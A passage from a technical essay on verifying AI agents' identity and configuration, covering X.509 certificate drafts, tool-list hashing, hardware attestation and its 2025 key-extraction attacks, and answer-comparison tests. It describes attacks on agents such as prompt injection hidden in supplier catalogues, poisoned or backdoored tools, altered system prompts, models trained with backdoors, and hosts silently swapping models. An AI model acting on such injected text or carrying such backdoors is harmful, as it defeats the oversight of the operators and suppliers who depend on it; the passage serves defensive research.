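An agent's model comes closest to this pattern when the host offers pinned versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine model developers in their survey use dated or versioned model names, but only two publish a list of the version each alias currently points to. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so a customer can request exactly the version it tested. But none of the nine developers lets outsiders confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety tests. One person scored the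 survey and a co-author audited the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable.

The other changes are less like firmware updates. Makers seldom sign prompt edits, memory changes continuously, and hostile text comes from outsiders. No single company could sign for the whole agent, because several organisations control parts of it.

A sceptic could reply that ordinary software has never met this standard either. A bank rewrites its website many times under one certificate, and customers don't expect a new one with every release. Conventional programs also read settings, store data and depend on remote services that change. Chauvin and colleagues cite a study from before large language models became common, which found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services it tested. Ordinary updates can also do serious damage. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike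 outage, which followed a faulty update to security software, at $5.4 billion to $10 billion.

This objection is right about the certificate's claim that the manufacturer holds the key, which a new prompt doesn't make false. The supplier can still invoice the manufacturer and hold it to its contracts. If that is all the supplier wants from the certificate, copying is the only one of the seven changes that matters, and only if the copy gets the key.

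The comparison is weaker for the software claim. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note that developers of ordinary software choose when to adopt a new version of a component and can test it first, whereas a hosted model may change without a new version or address. Ordinary remote services change too, but their providers usually publish versions and promise a level of service. A model's host doesn't specify how the model will behave in a particular customer's application, so the customer can test it only against its own expectations. In the paper's small trial, database code written by a model passed every test one day and failed one the next, under the same model name. The trial used only 25 prompts, run by hand through a web page, and random variation could explain the failure. A customer would find it just as hard to tell random variation from a change in the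 model.

Agents differ most from ordinary software in how easily a change can affect their decisions. In a conventional purchasing program, a supplier's catalogue can change the spending limit only through a bug. An agent's model receives catalogue text through the same input as the manufacturer's instructions. Existing measurements are also a poor guide to whether an agent's decisions have changed. A routine kernel patch alters the boot record and can prevent the harness from using its key until an administrator approves the new values, even though the agent would order the same bolts as before. Replacing the model could change every order without altering the boot record.

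### Extra requirements for an agent's credentials

Some experimental credentials include hashes of the model and its settings, which would cover part of the gap. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, discarding the old record of normal behaviour, and reinstating the agent only after new tests. This works only if the operator learns about the release, which requires either a pinned model or a host that announces its changes.

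The seven changes suggest eight requirements. The first two depend on the model's host, and the manufacturer can meet the others itself.

1. The harness calls the model by a pinned version. An auditor can read the name in the settings and check in the host's documentation that the host never reassigns it.
2. The host publishes a dated notice of every change to the weights, numerical precision, filters or routing behind that version. An auditor can compare the notices with regular outside monitoring and ask about any shift that has no matching notice.
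3. A signed record contains the model version, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt. To check it, the auditor changes one word of the prompt on a test copy, which should then get no credential until a named person signs a new record.
4. The harness refuses any tool that is missing from the record. The auditor adds a harmless tool to a test server and asks the agent to use it.
5. The agent can't place orders after a change to the record until it passes a fixed set of tests. The logs should show the change, the test results and the next order in that sequence.
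6. The harness stores the source of every memory entry. The auditor sends a false bank account number from a test supplier, then has the operator find and delete everything that came from that supplier.
7. Software outside the model enforces the limits on quantities, prices and payees. The auditor hides an instruction to order 100,000 bolts in a test catalogue, and also submits such an order directly in case the model ignores the instruction. The software must block the order both times.
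8. Each running copy has its own key and its own name, and spending limits apply to all copies together. The auditor starts two copies and revokes one, which should stop that copy and leave the other working. The auditor then has several copies place orders that exceed the shared limit only in total.

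## Can a certificate be tied to an agent's model, prompt and tools?

An agent's certificate could include a signed record of its model, prompt and tools, because X.509 lets anyone define extra fields. If someone changed the purchasing agent's prompt in June, the agent would no longer match its March certificate, and the supplier could refuse its orders. Several engineers and researchers published designs for agent credentials in 2026. Some of these designs record only the agent's owner and permissions, while others compare its current configuration with an approved one.

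### A draft certificate profile without the configuration

Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, proposes an extension called AgentIdentity. Sharif works at CyberSecAI, a London company, and submitted the draft to the IETF as an individual. No working group has adopted it. The extension has nine fields:

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| agentVersion | Version of the extension's format, currently 1 | Yes |
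| trustLevel | A number from 0 (unknown) to 4 (critical) | Yes |
| capabilities | Names of permitted actions, such as "purchase" | Yes |
| ownerOrganization | The organisation accountable for the agent | Yes |
| platformIdentifier | The system that manages the agent | Yes |
| maxDelegationDepth | How many further steps of delegation the agent may start | No |
| killSwitchURI | An address for stopping the agent | No |
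| agentClass | The agent's line of work, such as 9 for procurement | No |
| signingKeyHash | Hash of a separate key for signing messages | No |

No field holds a hash of the model, the system prompt or the tools. The only hash covers a public key, and agentVersion gives the version of the extension's format, not of the agent. Sharif reserves an identifier for an agentModel attribute but doesn't define its contents. The manufacturer could therefore replace the model, the prompt and every tool, and the certificate would stay valid until it expired, which could take up to a year under Sharif's recommended limit.

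The trust level limits what the agent may do. An agent at level 2 may change records, one at level 3 may also buy and pay, and one at level 4 may take irreversible actions if a person approves them. When an order arrives, the supplier must check that the action is on the capabilities list and that the trust level is high enough for it. Sharif's sample certificate fails this test because it belongs to a level 2 procurement agent whose capabilities include buying and approving purchase orders, which both require level 3.

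A CA that follows the draft must check that the request comes from an authorised platform working for the owner, and that the owner controls the domain in the agent's SPIFFE ID. It doesn't have to check that the capabilities listed in the certificate are accurate, only that their names are in the right format, so the list is the owner's statement of what the agent may do. An agent whose certificate lists only supplier searches could still have a working payment tool.

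Other drafts from 2026 also focus on who is responsible for an agent. *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) puts the agent's identifier, its owner's identifier and the scope of its authority into a certificate, because agents could otherwise state all three without proof. *AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3* (Wei, 2026) ties the agent's key to a natural person. These details strengthen the key claim because they help a supplier find whoever is responsible for a bad order.

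### A certificate that depends on the tool list

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it chooses to do. Its tools determine what it can do, since an agent without a payment tool can't pay anybody. Conversations, memories and users' instructions influence what it chooses. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, but the harness handles tools and conversation separately and can apply different rules to them. Tools change fairly rarely, so Zhou requires a person or organisation to approve each change. Conversations change constantly, so Zhou's system records them in a tamper-evident log instead.

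Zhou's certificate extends X.509 with these items:

- the model's provider, name and version
- the tool list, with an identifier, version, hash and permissions for each tool
- limits on the agent's authority, such as which models it may use and how far it may delegate
- a statement of how reproducible the agent's output is, for a separate check that reruns the model

The issuer puts the tool entries into a standard order and format, so that the same list always gives the same bytes, and hashes the result:

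H_cert = SHA-256(canonical(all entries of the form (identifier, version, hash, permissions)))

When the agent asks for access at time t, the verifier hashes its current tool list in the same way to get H(t). It allows access only if

H(t) = H_cert

The verifier also checks the signatures up to a trusted root, the limits on the agent's authority, and whether the CA has revoked the certificate. In hardware attestation terms, H_cert is the reference value and the current tool list is the evidence.

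Suppose the purchasing agent has three tools in March. As in the boot example, a toy hash stands in for SHA-256. It joins the tools' two-digit hashes into one number, in alphabetical order by tool name, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Situation | Catalogue search | Payment | Place order | Send email | Joined number | Remainder | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CA issues the certificate | 31 | 62 | 18 | none | 316218 | 95 | Allowed |
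| Someone adds an email tool | 31 | 62 | 18 | 47 | 31621847 | 41 | Refused |
| The manufacturer fixes a bug in its payment tool | 31 | 63 | 18 | none | 316318 | 01 | Refused |
| Another company rewrites the closed catalogue server | 31 | 62 | 18 | none | 316218 | 95 | Allowed |

A SPIFFE certificate would stay valid after someone added the email tool. Because 41 doesn't equal 95, a verifier following Zhou's rule refuses access until someone approves the new tool list and the issuer signs a new certificate.

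The bug fix causes the same refusal, and ordinary changes like this are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked successive versions of MCP tool servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year, at under 100 microseconds each, and calls this negligible. The estimate leaves out the time a person needs to approve the changes. To reduce the work, Zhou would let a certificate accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, and renew short-lived certificates automatically. Both measures can let in code that nobody has reviewed, which weakens the requirement for explicit approval.

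Zhou tested the design on five cooperating research agents that made real calls to Anthropic's Claude models. The design caught all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, a tool with altered code, and a switch from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Haiku 4.5. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks, and it added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. OAuth 2.1 caught none of the seven, but that comparison shows little, because OAuth doesn't check tool lists or models and Zhou chose the attacks.

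To recompute the hash, a supplier needs the manufacturer's complete tool list, which may be confidential. Zhou's alternative is BBS+, a signature scheme that lets the agent prove its tools match the certificate without revealing them. Verification then takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of 0.097 milliseconds, which is still short compared with a typical tool call.

### What a tool-list hash misses

Zhou hashes the source code of an open tool. The issuer can't see a closed tool's code, so it instead hashes the public description, which consists of the name, the version and the format of the inputs and outputs. Zhou acknowledges that the operator of the catalogue server can therefore rewrite the program behind the description without changing the hash. *MCP-38*, a 2026 catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists this kind of attack, in which a backdoor is added to a server's code while its interface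 stays the same.

Public registries don't help much. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 MCP servers. It could compare only descriptions, package names and network addresses, because the registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent repeated test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had kept the version numbers fixed. Some of the changes may be harmless, but a certificate that relied on those version numbers would not have reflected any of them.

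Their remedy is to record a tool's answers to a set of test inputs when somebody approves it, then later rerun a secret random selection of those inputs and compare the answers. In one test with 32 random inputs, replacement versions of eight tools got past an exact comparison only 0.6% of the time. Replacements for two other tools always got through, because no input in the set made them answer differently from the originals. The method also can't detect a tool that returns the right answers while secretly copying the agent's messages to an attacker.

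The tool's operator could instead vouch for the code. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a signed record that covers a tool's program, configuration and switchable features, and the outside services it depends on. An agent's certificate could include a hash of that record in place of the public description. The operator decides what to declare, so an auditor would have to look for omissions.

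Some agents can also do new things without any change to their tool list. Zhou points out that a certificate may correctly record a tool for running code without showing what code the agent will run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do whatever the package allows.

The check also depends on an accurate tool list. The verifier hashes whatever list it receives, so a compromised harness could send the March list instead of the current one. Zhou's prototypes include a gateway between the agent and its tools, which makes this substitution harder because the gateway can observe the calls routed through it.

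Zhou's certificate identifies the model only by provider, name and version, so a host can change the weights and keep the same name. The hash doesn't include the system prompt, so a manager could delete the spending limit from the prompt and H(t) would still equal H_cert. The manufacturer controls the prompt and changes it only occasionally, as it does the tools, but the prompt also influences what the agent chooses to do, so it doesn't fit neatly into Zhou's distinction.

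### Adding the prompt

A designer can also hash the prompt. *KYA* (2026) describes a system that hashes 18 agent settings, including the system prompt, tools, model and access level. When a setting changes, the system records the difference and flags it for the operator to review. The design doesn't cover changes in a hosted model's behaviour, the tools' environment or the documents the agent retrieves. These happen outside the settings, so the hash can't detect them.

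*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats a stricter version as a direction for research. The credential would depend on the prompt, model identifier, tool list and memory, and a change to any of them would invalidate it, much as changing the kernel alters the result of a measured boot. This is difficult because prompts are written in ordinary language. Correcting a spelling mistake and removing the spending limit both change the hash, and the hash doesn't show which edit matters.

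### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a system that checks the model, a tool and the prompt, and measured which attacks it stops. The two researchers, from California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, combined five sets of checks:

- **Identity**: the sender must sign its request with its own key.
- **Certificate**: a CA that belongs to the federation must have issued the sender's certificate, and the certificate must be in date and not revoked. Each organisation runs its own CA, which may vouch only for that organisation's agents.
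- **Configuration**: before the model runs, software compares the model, one chosen tool and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with approved values.
- **Tool calls**: fixed rules block an agent from changing another organisation's records, processing a transaction twice or reading many sensitive records at once.
- **Log**: the system signs a record of each allowed action. This blocks nothing but helps with later investigations.

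Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handled student admissions, financial aid and similar work, and used two of them in the attack tests. They wrote 14 attacks and planned 75 trials of each, with five wordings run three times on each of five models. They started with no checks and then added the four blocking sets in turn. Five AI models read each transcript and voted on whether the system had stopped the attack.

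The table gives the percentage of trials in which it did. An asterisk marks a value that Nguyen and Husain inferred from how the checks work.

| Attack | No checks | + Identity | + Certificate | + Configuration | + Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned one | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27 | 27* | 27* | 100 | 100* |
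| Another organisation orders an unauthorised change | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Hidden instructions in data (prompt injection) | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| All 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Without the configuration check, nobody noticed the replaced model in any trial. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, worked normally, and the agent's key and certificate were unchanged. Some models refused to follow the altered prompt, which accounts for the 27%. Once software compared the model and the prompt with approved values, the result no longer depended on the model or the attacker's wording.

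The success rate of prompt injection stayed at about 52% because the attack leaves the approved model, prompt and tools in place. Agents resisted the attack in 93% of trials on one model and in none on two others.

The rise in the total from 43% to 84% depends on which attacks the researchers chose. The configuration check added 15 points, nearly all from the three attacks it targets. A set with more kinds of prompt injection would have produced a lower total. Agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without the checks and 92% with them, and all the checks for one request took about 174 microseconds.

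The 100% scores show that the comparison works when both values are accurate. The configuration report comes from the agent's own host, so an attacker who controls the host can report the approved model and prompt while running others. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware attestation as a defense but have not built it. Their tool check compares module and function names, not their code, so an edit inside the same function would probably pass.

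The simulation also ran in a single process and compared each agent's configuration with its own organisation's approved values. In the researchers' released software, the caller's CA writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into an identity token, each request carries a signed report of the current configuration, and the receiving organisation compares the two. Nguyen and Husain reviewed several open-source tools in October 2026 and found no other that offers this. A bolt supplier would need the released version, but the published results all come from the simulation.

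Other limits mostly affect the lower scores. The five models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all old or small by late 2026, and current models may refuse more or fewer of the attacks. Some early trials may have been scored on empty replies, because calls to three of the models failed. Scores for attacks that no check targeted still moved by 10 to 25 points between stages, which gives a rough measure of the noise.

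Four of the five judges were also among the tested models, so they sometimes graded their own transcripts. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, so a large bias from any one of them is unlikely, but they could still share the same mistakes. Nguyen and Husain measured three of the attacks only with no checks in place and at the stage that stops them, and inferred the other values. For the 11 attacks they measured at every stage, the total rose from 40% to 80%.

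Even a perfect version would protect the supplier mainly against outsiders and rogue employees. The manufacturer's own CA decides which values are approved, so the manufacturer can rewrite the prompt and issue a token with the new hash the same afternoon. A supplier that kept the hash from March could tell that the prompt had changed, but would have to ask for the new text to read it.

### Attestation tokens for models

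Hardware attestation can reduce the reliance on an honest host. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, extend the IETF's standard attestation message to AI. Their main additions are these:

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| ai-model-id | A unique identifier for the model |
| ai-model-hash | A hash of the model's weights and architecture |
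| training-data-id | An identifier for the training data |
| input-policy-digest | A hash of the rules on which inputs the agent may work with |
| capabilities | The agent's general functions |
| allowed-apis | The addresses that the agent may call |
| ai-sbom-ref | A reference to a list of the software that the agent depends on |

The weights hash is better evidence about the model than anything in the other designs. Fine-tuning the model changes the hash even if the name stays the same. The hash should cover the stored model file, so it would not reveal a later change to the copy loaded into memory.

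A customer can't hash the weights of a model that another company hosts, so Messous and colleagues propose that the token include the model's identifier, which the verifier checks against a statement from the provider. The supplier in the bolt example would then have to trust the provider about which model is running under that identifier.

The draft has no claims for prompts or tool definitions and mentions them only as possible future additions. Its input-policy hash covers conditions such as the region where the agent may work. The lists of functions and addresses resemble Sharif's capabilities. The operator of a listed address could change the service without changing the list.

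Messous and colleagues address more directly the fact that several organisations control parts of an agent. One token can contain others, each signed separately. The hardware owner can sign for the platform, the agent's operator for the harness, and each model's owner for its model. The lead verifier passes each part to a specialist verifier that holds the right keys, and normally rejects the whole token if one part fails. The manufacturer's CA could require such a token before issuing a certificate, although this works best if the model's host takes part.

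| Design | Model | System prompt | Tools | Who reports the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | No defined content | Not covered | Names of permitted actions | Nobody |
| Zhou | Provider, name and version | Not covered | Hash of the code, or of the public description | The agent, or a gateway |
| Nguyen and Husain | Comparison with the approved model | Hash | Module and function names | The agent's host |
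| Messous and colleagues | Hash of the weights, or an identifier for a hosted model | Not covered | Permitted functions and addresses | A lower layer, with hardware where available |

None of these token claims is a standard. Messous and colleagues submitted their draft as individuals and last revised it in February 2026, and it expired on 27 August. An earlier proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), suggested claims about what agents can do. It had already lapsed after a single version, published in June 2025. Messous and colleagues describe their own claims as measurable and Huang's capabilities as more abstract.

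*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) provides evidence about an individual model call rather than about the agent. The receipt is a signed message that combines the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and data from the hardware attestation. This draft is also an individual's work, and its March version was due to expire on 13 September. Such a receipt could give the supplier evidence about the model call behind a particular order, which a certificate from earlier in the day can't provide.

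## How can an outsider check which model is running?

A TPM in the manufacturer's rented server can prove that the approved harness started, but it proves nothing about the model, which runs on the host's machines. The harness can record the address it called and the model name returned with the answer, but the host chooses that name. For better evidence, the host has to attest its own machines, and someone then has to link the host's report to the harness's.

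In the bolt example, that could work like this:

1. The host starts its model server inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and loads the weights.
2. The harness connects and sends a nonce. The host returns a hardware-signed report that contains the nonce, a hash of the weights, and a hash of the public key that the server uses for this connection.
3. The harness checks the report, compares the weight hash with the approved value, and only then sends the prompt.
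4. The harness's own machine signs a second report, which covers the harness's code and a hash of the host's report.
5. The supplier checks both reports, or hires a verifier to do it.

The key hash in step 2 prevents an ordinary server from passing off a genuine machine's report as its own. Without step 4, the harness could collect a valid report and then send later orders to a cheaper model. The supplier also has to know that the measured harness enforces step 3, which means reading its code or trusting someone who has. A signed receipt for each model call, as in Tsyrulnikov's draft, would be more direct.

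### Virtual machines that the cloud provider can't read

In ordinary cloud computing, the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines side by side, can read and change everything inside them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) are processor features that prevent this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version and notes that most of the ideas carry over to Intel's. A small security processor on the AMD chip gives each virtual machine its own memory encryption key, which the hypervisor never receives. The hardware also detects when the hypervisor swaps or replays the machine's memory.

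When the virtual machine launches, the security processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents. It later signs a report of that hash with a key derived from values AMD set in the chip during manufacture. The verifier follows a certificate chain from that key to AMD. A rented virtual machine can therefore attest without relying on the cloud provider's virtual TPM.

The verifier still has to trust AMD, including its firmware and key service, and the code inside the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues point out that the hardware will correctly report the hash of an image even if the image contains a backdoor. The verifier also has to trust whoever physically holds the server, usually the same cloud company that the design treats as hostile in its role as hypervisor operator.

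### Graphics processors and the hash of the weights

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode starts the GPU in a protected state and encrypts its links to the main processor and to other GPUs. The GPU also produces its own signed report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how a verifier checks this report together with Intel's report on the virtual machine. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds.

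Neither report automatically identifies the model. The launch hash covers the virtual machine's initial contents, and the weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, normally load later. A host can bring them into the evidence in several ways:

- The startup code contains the approved hash and refuses any weights file that doesn't match. Because the launch hash covers this code, it indirectly covers the choice of model.
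- The startup code hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the result in a part of the report that the software can fill in, or in a register.
- The model's owner encrypts the weights so that an altered file won't decrypt, and gives the key only to a virtual machine that passes attestation. MITRE lists this kind of authenticated encryption as its control for the integrity of weights.

In each case the verifier relies on the measured code to work correctly, so a bug in that code could let another model through. The verifier also needs a reference value to compare with the model's hash. Anyone can hash an open-weight model, but only the developer of a closed model can say which hash belongs to the version used in its published tests. A hash taken when the model loads does not detect later changes, and MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes continuous attestation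 at run time as "largely undefined".

### What attestation costs

Asad and Grunseid ran models on one Intel server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, switching the protection on and off between runs. With good settings, the protected models produced text about 1–3% more slowly. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed more, by 10–13%.

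Poorly configured software lost 30–40% of its performance. The protection encrypts the channel between the server and the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command the server sends. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, a step took 2.4 times as long when the server sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it sent them in a single batch.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in low figures. They didn't measure how long attestation and startup take, or test whether the protection holds. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an academic study, found a similar loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs. For models that run entirely on Intel processors, it found less than 10% lower throughput and less than 20% extra delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the relative slowdown on an H200 shrinks as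 requests get longer and the server handles more of them at once. Speed is therefore a weak reason for a host to refuse attestation.

### The 2025 attacks on attestation keys

In 2025 researchers published several physical attacks on these systems, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The researchers placed a device between the server's memory modules and their slots. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Battering RAM and TEE.fail both work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker can learn from repetitions or reuse old data.

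The worst consequence for attestation was the theft of signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail recovered a complete key that Intel machines use to certify their attestation keys. Someone with such a key can sign a report that an approved program is running in a TEE when it is actually on an unprotected machine, and the signature and certificate chain will verify. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that key extraction "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". The researchers behind TEE.fail told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's GPUs are affected too, because their attestation relies on the processor's protected virtual machine.

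Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their products will resist physical attacks. Intel said the new research doesn't change its earlier position (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

The vendors' position makes sense for a company that rents a cloud server and worries about a rogue administrator working remotely. It is much less helpful to the bolt supplier, who wants to know whether the host has secretly substituted a cheaper model, because a host that owns its servers can attach whatever it likes to them. If the host rents its servers, the cloud company would have to take part in the deception, which is less likely.

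A hardware fix would require a new memory encryption engine inside the processor. *TEE Anchor* notes that an older Intel design for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack, but that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. The paper calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes, and proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they run. A verifier could then refuse a report from a machine that no known organisation has endorsed. The verifier would still depend on the endorsing organisation to guard its server rooms.

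*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that used only software, without physical access, to extract the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's "Milan" processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A cautious verifier would refuse reports from those chips. AMD has addressed some related attacks. Asad and colleagues report that its current firmware checks for one kind of memory manipulation at startup and includes the result in the attestation report.

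### TRACE

Even a sound hardware report provides only part of the evidence about an agent. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for records of what an agent ran. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over the specification.

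A TRACE record is a single Entity Attestation Token (EAT). PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the page for the software package, shows a sample with these main parts:

| Part | Sample content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The SPIFFE ID of an agent that processes payments |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | An AMD SEV-SNP machine and its launch measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, and whether the system enforces them |
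| Tools | A hash of the record of tool calls, and the number of calls |
| Build | Evidence of how the developers built the software |
| Appraisal | The verifier's verdict and the policy it applied |

The record also links to an entry in a public log, so that nobody can quietly replace it later.

The model in the sample is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so the operator of the payments agent can't compute their hash and would have to get it from Anthropic. The sample's only hardware measurement comes from the AMD machine. If the model runs elsewhere, that measurement doesn't support the weights hash, which is then an unverified claim. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own attested GPUs could fill in the same field with a measurement.

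TRACE is still a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. It supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100, and it has a reference implementation that enforces rules on MCP tool calls. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads of the package in ten weeks, but automated systems often download packages repeatedly, so the total is weak evidence of how many companies use it. The announcement reports no tests against attackers.

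According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OPAQUE argues that a company needs such records even when it holds the weights and controls the servers, because neither proves that the approved model ran unmodified. But a TRACE record is no more trustworthy than the hardware that signs it. Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP doesn't rule out side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing.

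### Binding one action to one machine

An ordinary signed log of an agent's actions is weak evidence because the software being checked also writes the log. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ties each log entry to a hardware report and has a separate verifier check it, following the division of roles in RFC 9334. The TPM signs a quote that covers the machine's registers, a fresh nonce and a hash of the recorded outcome. One register holds a measurement of the model.

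Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Verifier's result |
|---|---|
| Correct registers and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different model measurement in the register | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome attached to a valid quote | Rejected |

In the second case, the agent's log shows a properly authorised action, but the quote shows that the machine was not running the declared model, a mismatch the log alone would not have revealed.

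Sokolov demonstrated the logic of the design on a single workstation, using a program that imitates a TPM, a simplified verifier and an invented log entry. The "model measurement" was a placeholder because the experiment used no model. Sokolov states these limits and names a test with real hardware and a real model file as the next step. The design also needs the host to measure the model into a register, which not every deployment does.

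Two IETF drafts would attach evidence to each model output. Sharif's second proposal, separate from the certificate profile, would have developers sign their weights and hosts sign outputs with keys tied to particular copies of a model. The threats it lists include providers silently substituting weaker models. A dishonest host could still sign a weaker model's answer, but the customer would then hold signed evidence of a false statement. The IETF draft on inference chains (2026) requires either a hardware quote or a mathematical proof for each output. Both drafts are specifications without supporting experiments.

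### Testing the answers

A supplier can also look for evidence in the model's answers, which requires no special hardware. The simplest method is to send the same prompts to the running model and a trusted copy, then compare the answers. This works only if one model's answers resemble each other more than they resemble another model's.

Zhou measured this for nine models from seven providers, with settings that remove deliberate randomness. The main measure, CharMatch, counts the positions at which two answers have the same character and divides by the length of the longer answer. "Order 500 bolts" and "Order 500 M8 bolts" match in the first 10 positions, and the longer text has 18 characters, so they score 10/18, or 0.56. An early insertion can lower the score a lot. Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words the answers share by the number of distinct words across both, is 3/4,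 or 0.75, for the same pair.

The table shows the average CharMatch score between repeated answers from the same model:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The highest score is 5.8 times the lowest. Answers from different models scored 0.114 on average, so even Kimi K2.5's answers resembled each other slightly more than answers from different models did.

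These scores reflect the hosting services as much as the models. Zhou cites earlier work in which researchers regenerated output with fixed settings and more than 98% of it was identical, and a system that reached 100% on one type of GPU. Zhou instead sent requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to various hosts, and a change of host between requests may have lowered some scores. The three models marked as reasoning models, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5, also write hidden working before they answer, so small differences have more time to grow. The size of the study is unclear because nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000 calls, but Zhou counts 5,400.

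One comparison is weak evidence, so a tester needs many prompts to reach a reliable verdict. Jaccard similarity separated same-model pairs from different-model pairs best, but even at its cut-off of 0.408, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 41 percentage points. Zhou therefore combines four measures and flags an answer if any one falls below its cut-off. This catches more substitutions but also wrongly flags more answers from honest hosts.

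In another experiment, Zhou trained hidden backdoors into three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested whether comparisons with the originals would expose them. With 10 prompts, the test detected about 99% of the altered models, and the lowest rate in any of the 357 configurations was 90%. But the altered models scored only 0.057 against their originals, lower than the average between unrelated models. The training had evidently changed their ordinary answers a great deal, so an attacker who preserved those answers would be harder to catch.

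### Replaying past orders

A host that recognises test prompts can run the declared model for them and a cheaper one for everything else. Replay avoids this problem by checking real orders afterwards. The verifier reruns the declared model on an order's recorded prompt with the same settings, and compares the new answer with the recorded one.

Zhou derives a limit on what can escape such a check. Let p be the share of orders on which the running model's answer would fail the comparison with the declared model's. If the verifier picks n orders at random, the chance that all of them pass is

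(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose all of them do pass. The verifier can rule out any p so large that this result would have had a probability below some small value α. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With 100 replays and 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.970. The running model's answers therefore fail the comparison in at most about 3% of cases. Zhou's table uses 99% confidence, which gives a limit of 4.5%.

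| Replays, all passing | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

If the agent places 2,000 orders a month, 3% is 60 orders. A dishonest host or operator could swap the model for the orders that matter most. If it did so for 1% of orders, 100 random replays would miss all the swapped orders 37% of the time.

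The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- **The choice is random.** The verifier must pick from all the real orders, after the answers exist.
- **The records are genuine.** Zhou has both sender and receiver sign a hash of each message, so a compromised agent can't rewrite the supplier's messages afterwards.
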